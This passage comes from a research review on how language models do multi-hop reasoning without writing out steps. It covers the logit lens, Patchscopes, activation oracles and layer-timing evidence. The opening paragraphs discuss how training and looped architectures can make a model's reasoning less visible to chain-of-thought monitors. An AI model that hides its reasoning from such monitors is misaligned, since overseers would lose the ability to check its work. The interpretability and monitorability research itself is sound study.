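Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without written steps, and that some changes to the architecture also help. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains.

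draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. However, perplexity falls when developers add layers, parameters or training data, so the correlation doesn't identify what helps a model combine facts. It might have more layers left after finding the bridge entity, or it might simply recall each fact more easily.

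Astra may also have a different architecture. draganover cites reports that it is a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers several times. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* describes a technique that improved Astra's performance but leaves less of its thinking visible. Astra's gains might therefore come from extra passes through its layers as well as from better pretraining.

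### What a score can't reveal about the route

A model that answers "radon" to the question about Tesla may have first found the number 86 and then the element with that number. It may instead have compared several likely ages and elements at once and picked the pair that fitted best. Greenblatt's questions make a memorised answer unlikely, but a correct answer doesn't show which of these two methods the model used.

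Wrong answers are just as ambiguous, because any of several steps could have failed. Gemini correctly named the flower of the Nth state to join the union when N was given as Alexander Pushkin's age at death, but failed when N was given as the atomic number of nickel. That number is 28, and the 28th state is Texas, so neither fact seems especially obscure. Gemini might have failed to find 28, found it too late to look up Texas, or found Texas too late to recall its flower. A repair for one of these failures might not help with another.

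Researchers can tell such failures apart by reading or replacing hidden states, but Google, Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the weights of these models. Outsiders can change the prompt and read the output, but they can't copy a hidden state from one layer to another, and they generally don't know how many layers a model has. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a standard way to estimate how much step-by-step computation a model can do without writing anything, as part of a call for companies to disclose how much latent reasoning their architectures allow. This estimate would show whether a model can do enough steps for a long chain, but not the layer at which it found the number 28.

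The failures on four-hop questions, and on sums followed by another lookup, suggest that large models still have trouble with lookups in sequence. These failures don't show that the cause is the same as in small models, where bridge entities may appear after the layers that could use them.

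## How can a hidden state be turned into words?

When a model's weights are public, researchers can look for a representation of John Lennon in the hidden states of the Imagine prompt, but they first need a way to turn those lists of numbers into words. Some methods do this with a single fixed calculation. Others give a state to a language model, which writes a description of it. This can recover more information but may also add facts that the state didn't contain.

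### The logit lens

The logit lens treats a state from any layer as if it came from the top layer. It normalises the state and then applies the output matrix that normally scores the next token:

p = softmax(LayerNorm(h) W)

Here h is the hidden state, LayerNorm is the model's final normalisation, W is the output matrix, and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities. *J-Space*, an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, compares this calculation to asking which token the model would produce if the later layers added nothing.

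A researcher could look for Lennon by taking the state at "Imagine" after layer 10 and checking how highly "John" ranks among the tokens in the vocabulary. Repeating this for every layer would show where "John" rises in the ranking.

The logit lens often misses entities in the early layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) explains that the lens assumes every layer represents a concept in the same way. This is roughly true of the last few layers, but an early layer may represent Lennon in a form that the output matrix can't decode. The model also uses this matrix to predict the next token, and the word after "Imagine" is "is". In the top layers, the lens may therefore show "is" at this position even if the state still contains information about Lennon.

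Names with several tokens cause another problem, because the lens scores one token at a time. Scoring only the first token of "John Lennon" is simple, but "John" could also be the start of "John Cage". Averaging the scores of all the tokens takes the surname into account, but a state that represents Lennon may give "Lennon" a low probability until the model has written "John".

The type of average matters too. Suppose one state gives "John" a probability of 20 per cent and "Lennon" 1 per cent, while another gives them 20 and 0.1 per cent. The average probabilities are almost the same, at 10.5 and 10.05 per cent. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and converting back gives 4.5 and 1.4 per cent, a much clearer difference.

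*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) tested how well pieces of a word identify the whole. The test used 500 words that are single tokens in five models, and split each into two pieces, such as "air" and "port". Every token has a direction in each model, which is a pattern in the hidden state that raises that token's score. The first piece's direction identified the right word among the 500 in 29 to 58 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The average of the two pieces' directions identified it in 23 to 67 per cent of cases, and did better than the first piece alone in four of the five models. Averaging ignores word order, so "black hole" and "hole black" get the same direction.

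### Lenses and probes that need fitting

A tuned lens is meant to correct the mismatch between layers. For each layer, researchers fit a matrix A and a vector b so that Ah + b is as close as possible to the top state, then apply the output matrix. This trains the lens to predict the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the output instead of that step. At the last position of the Imagine prompt, it might show "Yoko" at a layer where the state still mainly represents Lennon.

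They propose the Jacobian lens instead. For each layer, they measure how a small change to a state there would change the top-layer states at the same position and later ones. Averaging these effects over a thousand prompts gives a matrix J, and the reading is then:

p = softmax(LayerNorm(Jh) W)

The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves the state unchanged. Because J includes effects on later positions, the lens that uses J shows words that the state tends to make the model output at some point, not just the next word. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it showed "spider" in the middle layers, although "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Its readings were mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers, and its basic form can show only single tokens.

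A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on hidden states with known labels. A probe for performers would compute a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers for each performer and choose the performer with the highest sum. It can find information that doesn't correspond to any vocabulary token, but it can only choose among the performers in its training examples.

Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each unspoken entity in a set of two-hop prompts. They averaged the hidden states from prompts that point to the entity through different clues, then subtracted the average over all entities. When they approximated each probe with a mix of 25 token directions from the Jacobian lens, the mix typically explained only about 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance. A short list of words may therefore leave out most of what distinguishes one entity from another in a hidden state.

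### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, let the model describe its own hidden states. Biran and colleagues used the method to look for bridge entities. For the Imagine question, it works like this:

1. Run "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and record the state at "Imagine" after one layer, the source layer.
2. Start a second run on a prompt that gives three names with short descriptions and ends with a placeholder, "x". It begins "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East" and continues in the same form with Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung.
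3. At a chosen layer of this second run, the target layer, replace the state at "x" with the recorded one.
4. Let the model continue and generate text. If it writes something like "John Lennon: John Lennon was an English singer", count Lennon as decodable at the source layer.

The examples lead the model to repeat a name and describe it. The second run doesn't include the Imagine prompt, so any information specific to that prompt has to come from the inserted state. If the target layer is the last one, no layers remain to process the state, so the method is the same as the logit lens.

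Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied a similar prompt to the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on LLaMA. They took the state at "Wales" from each early layer and inserted it at the same layer of the second run.

| Layer | Generated description, shortened | What it seems to describe |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom | Wales |
| 3 | A country in Europe | Wales |
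| 4 | A title of female sovereigns or queens consort | The title, without a particular holder |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife | The title, without a particular holder |
| 6 | Diana, first wife of Prince Charles | Diana |

At first, the state reflects little more than the word "Wales". Attention then brings in information from the words before it, and by layer 6 the model can identify Diana.

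Patchscopes was also tested on 200 famous and 200 obscure entities. The generated descriptions became more similar to Wikipedia's over roughly the first five layers, then slowly less similar. The decline may be a side effect of the method. When the state is inserted at a high layer, later positions can still attend to what the lower layers computed for the letter "x" itself, which may interfere with the generated text. The state at a later layer may therefore still encode an entity that Patchscopes fails to name.

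Patchscopes can find entities in early hidden states because it runs those states through further layers, while the logit lens sends them straight to the output matrix. Biran and colleagues mapped which pairs of source and target layers revealed the bridge entity in LLaMA 2 13B. The successes fell into two groups, one from early source layers and one from late source layers. In almost all of the late-layer successes, they inserted the state after the final layer, which is roughly the same as using the logit lens.

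Extra layers don't help with every kind of reading. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a different Patchscopes prompt to find out which token the model would predict next. Their method beat the logit lens and the tuned lens from layer 10 upward, but was no better than the logit lens in the first ten layers.

### The comparison with trained probes

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also compared Patchscopes with linear probes on 12 kinds of fact in GPT-J. They took hidden states from the names of companies, countries and other subjects, and inserted them into prompts for one attribute, such as "The largest city in x". Patchscopes recovered a company's chief executive in 47.8 per cent of cases, and the probe in 5.0 per cent. Patchscopes did significantly better than the probes on six of the 12 kinds of fact and significantly worse on one.

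The probe had a serious disadvantage in the test on chief executives. It could only output names from its training examples, and few companies share a chief executive, so the right answer would often have been missing. With only a few possible answers, such as the position an athlete plays, the two methods performed about equally well (72.2 per cent for Patchscopes and 75.9 per cent for the probe).

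The scoring also favoured Patchscopes. The probe had one guess for each state, while Patchscopes was counted as correct if the answer appeared within 20 generated tokens for any target layer. The result therefore shows that Patchscopes is useful when there are too many possible answers to list in advance, but it exaggerates how much more information Patchscopes finds than the probe.

### Which run found the bridge entity?

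A state may identify the company without containing the chief executive's name. The layers of the second run can then look up the name. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that this later computation can add information. They claim only that the state and the later computation are together enough to produce the answer.

The same problem affects the search for Lennon. Suppose that at layer 5, the state at "Imagine" represents the song and the request for its performer, but not yet Lennon himself. A researcher inserts it at layer 3 of a 32-layer model. The second run then has 29 layers in which to find the performer, and it may well write "John Lennon". Lennon is decodable at layer 5 in this case, but the original run hasn't resolved the first hop by then. It might do so a few layers later, or not at all. (Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used the extra layers to correct some wrong two-hop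 answers.)

The second run might name Lennon even if the state represented only the song, since most descriptions of "Imagine" mention him. To check, one could read the same position in "The spouse of the producer of Imagine is" or another prompt about someone or something else connected with the song. If Lennon appeared just as often when he wasn't the answer to the first hop, the readings would reflect his general association with the song.

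The second run's output could also reflect little of what the state contains. Gong and colleagues cite *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026), which found that familiar word associations can override the information in an inserted state. To guard against a similar problem in their own method, they kept the list of possible concepts fixed and replaced only the state with one from a paired prompt. The ranking shifted towards the concept the paired prompt called for, so the readings did depend on the state. This control doesn't show whether the model had finished the first hop, because a state that holds only clues to a concept might also shift the ranking.

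The logit lens avoids this objection because it adds no attention or MLP layers that could look up another fact. If "John" ranks high at layer 12, a second run of a model can't be the reason. But the logit lens may miss Lennon in a state that does represent him. The first layer at which Patchscopes names an entity may therefore be earlier than the layer where the model first represents it, while the first layer at which the logit lens does so may be later.

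### Many attempts and noisy text

Biran and colleagues inserted each hidden state at every target layer and sampled three generations each time. If any generation named the bridge entity, they counted the entity as present at the source layer. For a 32-layer model, this gives 96 generations per source layer and about 3,000 per question.

With so many attempts, even rare accidental mentions of the bridge entity matter. If each generation had a 0.1 per cent chance of naming it by accident, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one false hit would be about 9 per cent for a single source layer and 95 per cent for a whole question. The true figures would be lower because attempts from neighbouring layers produce similar text, but the chance rate still needs measuring. Many of Biran and colleagues' bridge entities are famous, which makes accidental mentions more likely.

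False hits also distort estimates of when an entity first appears. If the model resolves the first hop at layer 9, and each earlier layer has a 9 per cent chance of a false hit, the model will seem to resolve the hop before layer 9 on more than half of the questions. Counting how often the same procedure names a wrong but equally famous performer would give a baseline for false hits.

Liu and colleagues found that early-layer states can produce almost random text, which often mentions common entities such as countries and cities. Some of these happen to match the bridge entity. They measured how similar each generated text was to the original question and tried three filters:

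- A global filter removes the least similar texts across the whole dataset.
- A local filter keeps only the most similar texts for each question.
- A layer filter discards everything from below a chosen source layer.

Most filter settings barely changed the results, but removing 90 per cent of the texts made entities decodable only at later layers. On two-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the average first layer at which the bridge entity was decodable at the source position rose from 4.6 to 6.3 with the global filter and 5.4 with the local one. For the final answer of four-hop questions, the average at the same position rose more, from 4.6 to 10.3 with the global filter and 7.0 with the local one. The layer at which an entity first seems to appear can therefore depend heavily on how researchers filter the output.

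If a question is about countries, a similarity filter may keep a random sentence about the wrong country or a chance mention of the right one. It may also remove a correct description that is worded very differently from the question. Results that hold with and without filtering are more convincing, but filtering doesn't address the objection that the second run may do the lookup itself. If the second run worked out the performer of "Imagine", the text it produced would look very relevant to the question.

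### Models trained to read hidden states

Patchscopes uses a model that has not been trained to describe inserted states. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025) instead trains a language model, the oracle, to answer questions about another model's hidden states. The oracle's prompt contains a question in ordinary words and placeholders where the states are inserted. For example, a researcher could insert states from the Imagine prompt and ask which musician they refer to.

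Tests of activation oracles include recovering secret words from models trained to hide them and recovering biographical facts that fine-tuning had added to a model. Finding a bridge entity is a different task, because the model under study has to work out the entity during the run. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what a state represents and what an oracle can put into words. If an oracle fails to name Lennon, the state might therefore still represent him.

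A natural-language autoencoder needs no labelled answers for its main stage of training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model, V, to describe a state in words and another, R, to rebuild the state from that description. The two models learn to reduce the average error:

error = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

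A description scores well if R can rebuild h from it. The descriptions accounted for about 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the states, but they contained many false details. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

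This kind of error is a particular problem for multi-hop questions. A reader that invents specific names related to the topic could name Lennon after seeing only a state about "Imagine", and it would wrongly appear to have found the bridge entity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their reader could in principle infer things that the state doesn't encode. They think question-answering oracles have a further weakness, because an oracle can use the question itself to make a plausible guess. When they trained such oracles, simply rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10 per cent in either direction.

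Gong and colleagues tested a trained reader on 2,400 incomplete multi-hop sentences that hint at an intermediate concept without naming it. To complete one of them, a model must name the boundary around an object whose gravity is strong enough to trap light. The intermediate concept is a black hole, and the answer is the event horizon. The reader, a public version of Oracle Lens for Qwen3.6-27B, writes short phrases about the model's hidden state after layer 44. The right concept appeared somewhere in the reader's ten outputs for only 2.17 per cent of the prompts, and as an exact match for 0.38 per cent.

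These low scores are weak evidence about trained readers in general, because layer 44 was a poor layer to read. Two versions of Gong and colleagues' own method, Concept Lens, found the right concept for only 1.08 and 2.79 per cent of the prompts at the same layer. In this model, the Jacobian lens gave its clearest readings of a concept's first token around layers 50 to 60. The comparison also has no baseline for how often Oracle Lens names the right concept when given an unrelated state.

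Concept Lens worked much better when it could use many layers. It takes likely first tokens from a lens and prompts the model to complete each one into a full concept. It then runs the model on each candidate placed in a fixed, unrelated passage, derives a direction from the resulting states, and ranks the candidates by how closely their directions match the original state. Across five models, the right concept ranked in the top ten at one or more layers for an average of 36.6 per cent of prompts with the Jacobian lens, and 54.5 per cent with a variant designed to work better in early layers. With randomly shuffled rankings, the figure was less than 0.1 per cent.

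The model sees the whole original prompt while it proposes candidates, so it can work out the intermediate concept from the clues. When Gong and colleagues gave it the correct first token, it completed the concept correctly 89.9 per cent of the time. The ranking step compares each candidate with the original state, but random shuffling is a weak test of that step. A harder test would include wrong concepts that fit the topic equally well, such as a neutron star alongside a black hole.

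## At which layers and positions is each hop resolved?

To locate the two lookups, Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to search the hidden states of two-hop questions for the bridge and answer entities. For questions that the models answered correctly, they describe three stages:

1. In the early layers, the model resolves the first hop at the source position, so the state at "Imagine" comes to represent John Lennon.
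2. In the middle layers, attention carries information from the source position to the last position.
3. In later layers, the model resolves the second hop at the last position, so the state at "is" comes to represent Yoko Ono.

The table gives the share of correctly answered questions in which Patchscopes found each entity, and the average layer at which it first did so.

| Model (number of layers) | Bridge at source position | Bridge at last position | Answer at last position |
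|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 15.3 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 66%, layer 12.2 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

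In all six models, the bridge entity appears at the source position in an earlier layer, on average, than the answer does at the last position. The gap ranges from 9.2 layers in LLaMA 2 13B to 3.6 in LLaMA 3 70B, which has twice as many layers.

Biran and colleagues tested for the transfer between the two positions in three ways. They blocked attention from the last position to the source position, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the model stopped answering correctly. They also checked whether the bridge entity was the top token of any attention or MLP update at the last position, and whether it could be decoded there with Patchscopes. At least one test detected a transfer in 78 to 97 per cent of correct cases, depending on the model. In LLaMA 2 13B, the average layer of first detection was 15.5, between the other two stages. The blocking test doesn't identify what information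 was transferred, which may have been Lennon's identity or only the fact that the question was about "Imagine".

Each average covers only the questions in which Patchscopes found the entity. In LLaMA 2 13B, it found the bridge at the source position in 49 per cent of questions and the answer at the last position in 71 per cent, so as few as 20 per cent of questions might be in both groups. The two averages could come largely from different questions, so their order doesn't show that the bridge came before the answer in any particular question, such as the one about Lennon and Ono.

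The layer of the second hop also depends on how it is measured. Biran and colleagues used the output matrix to decode updates at the last position, and recorded the first layer where an update had the model's eventual answer as its top token. In LLaMA 2 13B, MLP updates did so in 68.5 per cent of correct cases, at layer 33.1 on average, and attention updates in 28.8 per cent, at layer 32.0. Both averages are at least 15 layers after Patchscopes first finds the answer. The output matrix may fail to decode Ono at layer 17. Or the second run of Patchscopes may be doing the lookup, in which case the original run resolves the second hop much later than the table suggests.

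### What would a strict order require?

Let L(entity, position) be the first layer at which the model represents an entity at a given position. If the model resolves the hops in order, every question it answers this way must satisfy:

L(bridge, source) < L(answer, last)

The inequality is strict because attention at the last position can use only what lower layers computed at the source position. The averages for all six models fit this requirement.

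A stricter version of the account has Lennon himself reach the last position before the model looks up his spouse there:

L(bridge, source) < L(bridge, last) ≤ L(answer, last)

Here the last two layers can be equal, since attention could bring in Lennon and the MLP of the same layer could then add Ono. The averages for LLaMA 2 13B, LLaMA 3 8B and LLaMA 3 70B don't fit this version, because the answer appears at the last position 0.8 to 4.5 layers before the bridge does. In the other three models, the bridge appears there 0.9 to 2.7 layers before the answer.

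This result doesn't refute the whole sequential account. Once the state at "Imagine" represents Lennon, MLPs at that position may add facts about him, including his marriage to Ono. Attention at "is" could then extract Ono directly, much as in Geva and colleagues' account of how a model recalls a single fact. The representation of Lennon would never need to reach the last position, but the model would be doing part of the second hop at "Imagine", contrary to the third stage.

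*Distributional reasoning in LLMs* found the stricter order at the last position with the logit lens. When LLaMA 2 13B was asked for the first letter of the colour of a common banana, the scores of colour words rose in the middle layers, then gave way to the scores of letters at around layer 30. Several colours rose together, including yellow, brown and green, and the letters that followed had a similar ranking. The model may therefore carry forward a set of weighted candidates instead of a single bridge entity.

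The paper tested this idea on questions about celebrities' birthplaces. From about two-thirds of the way through the models' layers, a linear formula predicted the scores of the possible final answers from the scores of 117 countries, explaining more than half of the variation on average. This is a correlation, and the paper didn't test whether changing the country scores would change the answers. Its results could also be consistent with the Patchscopes averages for the same model, since an answer might be recoverable while the bridge candidates still score higher.

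Inserting the bridge entity gives more direct evidence on timing. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) used questions that refer to a country by a description, such as "the country of citizenship of" a named person. At the last token of the description, Shi replaced the hidden state with the model's own state for the country's name, taken from the sentence "This is about" followed by that name. Inserting this state at layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5 7B, or layers 6 to 12 of Qwen3 8B, raised accuracy from 3–6 per cent to 20–26 per cent, but inserting it at late layers failed. When the question named the country instead of describing it, accuracy was 22–34 per cent.

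Shi also blocked attention to the bridge from layer 24 of Qwen2.5's 28 layers upward, and the answers stayed intact. The second hop therefore seems to need the bridge from fairly early on and may continue to use it until late in the network. This supports the sequential account's central claim that a bridge entity can arrive too late to be useful, and the evidence doesn't depend on the layer at which some method first decodes the bridge. The experiment doesn't show when the models themselves produce the bridge.

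### Tracing an answer back through the layers

Yu and colleagues approached the problem from the other end. Their method, logit flow, starts with the predicted word and looks for the neurons that raised its probability. A neuron here is a small unit of an MLP or attention module that adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by how active the unit is. Its importance is:

importance = log p(s | h + v) − log p(s | h)

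In this formula, s is the predicted token, h is the hidden state entering the layer, and v is the scaled vector that the neuron adds. The probabilities come from applying the output matrix to each vector, as in the logit lens.

This calculation works best in the upper layers, where neurons raise the answer's score directly. Neurons in lower layers usually contribute by activating later neurons. To find these lower-layer neurons, Yu and colleagues took the 300 most important attention neurons for each prediction and measured how strongly each earlier MLP neuron activated them. Adding up the scores shows which layers and positions contributed to the answer.

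They first applied the method to 889 one-hop questions in Llama 2 7B, in the form "Mozart's mother is". They identified four stages:

1. **Entity subject enrichment**: MLP neurons at "Mozart" add general features of the composer.
2. **Entity attribute extraction**: attention neurons at the same position draw out his attributes, including the names of both parents.
3. **Relation subject enrichment**: MLP neurons at "mother" and at the last position build on the features that have arrived from "Mozart".
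4. **Relation attribute extraction**: attention and MLP neurons at "mother" and at the last position combine those features with the relation to produce "Maria".

The stages at the entity position correspond to the lower range of layers that Yu and colleagues identified (about 7 to 20), and those at later positions correspond to the upper range (about 20 to 31). As a check, they compared the scores of the correct relative and a conflicting one, such as Mozart's mother Maria and his father Leopold. The scores barely differed in any layer at the entity position, but the difference grew sharply from layers 19 and 20 onward at the relation and last positions. Second-hop questions asked on their own showed the same four stages.

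If a model needs nearly all its layers to recall one fact, it can't complete all four stages for Mozart's mother and then repeat them for her husband. A model that resolves the bridge entity late may still answer correctly, though, because the upper layers also hold factual knowledge.

In correctly answered two-hop questions such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", attention neurons at the relation positions mattered much less than in one-hop questions. Yu and colleagues suggest that the last position mainly uses features from "Mozart", which may activate knowledge about his mother, his spouse and his mother's spouse together. This is hard to reconcile with a process in which the model identifies Maria at "mother" and then passes that result to later positions.

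For the same model, the bridge can first be decoded with Patchscopes at an average layer of 8.9, while logit flow places the final stage of a single lookup above layer 20. Word order explains some of the difference, since Yu and colleagues used the possessive form and Biran and colleagues used the form with "of". The methods also differ in what they measure. Logit flow measures what raises the output word's score, while Patchscopes can detect an entity long before the model is ready to output it. Layer numbers from the two methods therefore shouldn't be combined into a single sequence of steps.

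### When the answer appears before the bridge

Liu and colleagues tested the sequential account on longer questions by applying the same Patchscopes procedure to the correct groups of their MQuAKE questions. In Llama 3 8B, the answer to four-hop questions was decodable at the last position from layer 4.24 on average, earlier than the first bridge entity at the source position (layer 5.61). They call this layer-order inversion.

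| Hops | First bridge at source position | Answer at last position | Questions in which the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | layer 4.61 | layer 10.11 | 37.2% of 258 |
| 3 | layer 4.08 | layer 4.64 | 46.0% of 185 |
| 4 | layer 5.61 | layer 4.24 | 69.8% of 116 |

Two-hop questions show no inversion on average, which agrees with Biran and colleagues' results, but more than a third of the individual questions do show one. That share covers only questions in which both entities were decodable. For Llama 3 8B, these were 258 of the 609 two-hop questions it answered correctly.

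The four-hop inversion remained under the two strongest filters on the generated text, but it shrank. The answer came first by 1.37 layers without filtering, 0.78 with the local filter and 0.17 with the global one. GPT-J's averages showed no inversion on four-hop questions, with the first bridge at layer 5.37 and the answer at 9.47. These averages are less certain because GPT-J's correct group has only 42 four-hop questions.

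Liu and colleagues explain their findings with a probabilistic version of Geva and colleagues' account. In this version, early MLPs recall many possible entities with varying strength, and attention then extracts the relevant ones. Recall happens "vertically" as a state passes through the layers at one position, and "horizontally" as later words add context. For example, a question that ends by asking for a country's official language could make "English" likely before the model has identified the country.

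On this view, a model can reach an answer by several routes, whose contributions add up. For two hops, with R for the route through the bridge entity and D for direct recall, their formula becomes:

P(e3) ≈ P(R) × P(e2 | e1, r1) × P(e3 | e2, r2) + P(D) × P(e3 | D) + other routes

The sequential account describes only the first term. When that term is large, the bridge will appear before the answer in most questions. When the direct route matters more, as Liu and colleagues expect for weaker models and longer questions, inversions should be more common. But the formula can fit almost any result, because Liu and colleagues don't estimate the probability of each route. Its value depends on whether experiments can show that the direct route affects the answer.

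To test this, they added random noise to the source entity's name and saved the resulting internal values. They then ran the undamaged question but replaced one value, at a chosen layer and position, with its noisy counterpart:

effect = P(answer in the clean run) − P(answer after the replacement)

If replacing a value has a large effect, the original value contributed to the answer. The tests covered hidden states, MLP outputs and attention outputs at the source position and at the last five tokens. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer values did more damage at the final tokens than at the source position, and the damage increased with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, replacements had much weaker effects at the final tokens than at the source position. Disrupting upper-layer attention at the last position also did clear damage, which fits the idea that these layers extract the answer.

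Liu and colleagues interpret the early values at the final tokens as an intuition-like signal that favours the right answer. But the noise enters only through the source entity's name, so the replaced values differ from the originals only in information that came from that name. This information could be an early guess at the answer, but it could also be the source entity's identity being passed to the last position. The results also don't closely match the inversions, since early values at the final tokens mattered most in GPT-J, whose averages show no inversion, and much less in Llama 3 8B, whose averages do show one.

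### Early guesses and the use of depth

An answer that Patchscopes decodes at layer 4 may be little more than a guess. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used the tuned lens to follow predictions through the layers of four models. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75 per cent of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. The model replaced almost 80 per cent of these early guesses by its last layer. On multiple-choice questions, the models ranked the valid options at the top in the first half of their layers and chose between them later.

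A similar process could explain some inversions. Early states at the last position might favour common answers of the right type, such as well-known countries or languages, before the model has computed which one is correct. Gupta and colleagues also found that when Llama 3 8B correctly recalled single facts from MQuAKE, one-token answers first appeared near the top of its ranking at about layer 20, some 16 layers later than the figure of 4.24 for four-hop answers. The tuned lens and Patchscopes measure different things, but the model is unlikely to resolve a four-hop answer that much earlier than a one-hop answer.

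Chance hits don't explain all of these results. If they alone determined which entity appeared first, and were equally common for both, the answer would come before the first bridge entity in about half of the questions. It does so in 37.2 per cent of two-hop questions, so the expected order is still more common there, but in 69.8 per cent of four-hop questions. Chance hits could still produce the four-hop figure if the answers to those questions are more common names than the first bridge entities. A baseline for false hits, measured separately for each number of hops, would help to show whether this is the case.

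The sequential account also predicts that questions with more hops should use later layers, because each hop must wait for the one before. Testing this prediction doesn't require decoding any particular entity. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found no evidence for it in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time on MQuAKE questions and measured how much this changed the computation at later positions. The average layer, weighted by the size of its effect, didn't increase with the number of hops.

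However, they used only 20 questions for each number of hops. Their measure also covers effects on later tokens, so it may miss a final lookup that only helps produce the next word. The sequential account places this kind of lookup at the last position.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, avoided this problem by requiring one-token answers and examining the state that produces them. They gave models short stories containing two to ten family relationships. In one, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model had to complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the logit lens began to show correct answers several layers earlier for short chains of relationships than for long ones. Patching experiments also suggested that models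 generally combined information over more layers as the chains grew.

These results give some support to the idea that models resolve later steps only after earlier ones, but the stories supplied all the facts. A model may use its layers differently when combining relationships given in a prompt than when recalling facts about Lennon. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* report clearer layer-by-layer lookup in models trained on artificial facts, but those models were also trained on multi-hop questions made from the same kinds of fact.

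## Does the model use the intermediate entity that can be decoded?

A hidden state in the Imagine prompt may represent John Lennon even if the model reaches "Yoko Ono" by a shortcut. Reading methods would find Lennon in either case. Three claims therefore need separate evidence:

1. The bridge entity is decodable. The evidence is a reading method that recovers Lennon more often than other singers who would fit the context.
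2. Changing the bridge entity changes the answer. The evidence is a swap that leads to the matching answer. If researchers replace the model's representation of Lennon with that of David Bowie, the model should answer "Iman". Any other new answer might only mean that the swap disrupted the model.
3. The answer normally depends on the bridge entity. The evidence is a test that removes Lennon, leaves everything else in place, and stops the model from answering "Yoko Ono".

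A successful swap doesn't establish the third claim, because a model that normally relies on the memorised link might still use a bridge entity that researchers insert. Removing the entity can make it seem unused even when the model normally uses it, because the model may have a second route to the answer.

The third claim matters for correcting what a model knows. Yang and colleagues point out that if a model has memorised a combined fact instead of inferring it, correcting the individual facts behind it will not change the answer.

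*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a clear case of information that is decodable but unused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read passages in a language that the text never named, such as Spanish, and then did one of several tasks. The Jacobian lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in every task. Gurnee and colleagues then replaced Spanish with French in the hidden states. This changed the model's answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when the task was to name a famous author in the passage's language, but the model still wrote fluent Spanish when the task was to continue the passage.

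A model can also use information that a reading method misses. In another test, the model continued a text with lines of regular width and broke them at about the right point, although the lens showed no numbers.

### Does stronger recall of the bridge affect the answer?

In February 2024, Yang and colleagues published a test of both hops in the LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. In the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

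For the first hop, they defined an entity recall score. It is the logit lens reading for the first token of the bridge entity's name, taken at the last token of the phrase that describes the entity:

recall(h) = log p("Stevie"), where p comes from the logit lens

They compared this score with the score for a prompt that describes someone else. They changed either the source entity, as in "the singer of 'Thriller'", or the relation, as in "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". They counted the first hop as a success if "Stevie" scored higher in the original prompt, which would happen half the time by chance. Changing the relation is the harder test because both prompts still name a song associated with Wonder.

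For the second hop, they defined a consistency score, which compares the model's prediction for the two-hop prompt with its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If p and q are the two sets of probabilities, the score is:

consistency = ½ Σ q log p + ½ Σ p log q

The sums run over every token in the vocabulary, and a higher score means the predictions are more alike. The score doesn't involve the correct answer. If the model is wrong about Wonder's mother but uses Wonder as a bridge, it should make the same mistake in both prompts.

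The last step is an intervention that connects the two scores. Yang and colleagues shifted the hidden state in the direction that raises recall most steeply:

h(α) = h + α ∇recall(h)

They then calculated whether consistency starts to rise as α increases from zero. If it does, slightly strengthening the representation of Wonder makes the model answer more as it would if the prompt had named him. Consistency would rise half the time by chance, and a model with random weights matched that rate.

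The table gives the highest success rate at any layer.

| Model | First hop, source entity changed | First hop, relation changed | Second hop |
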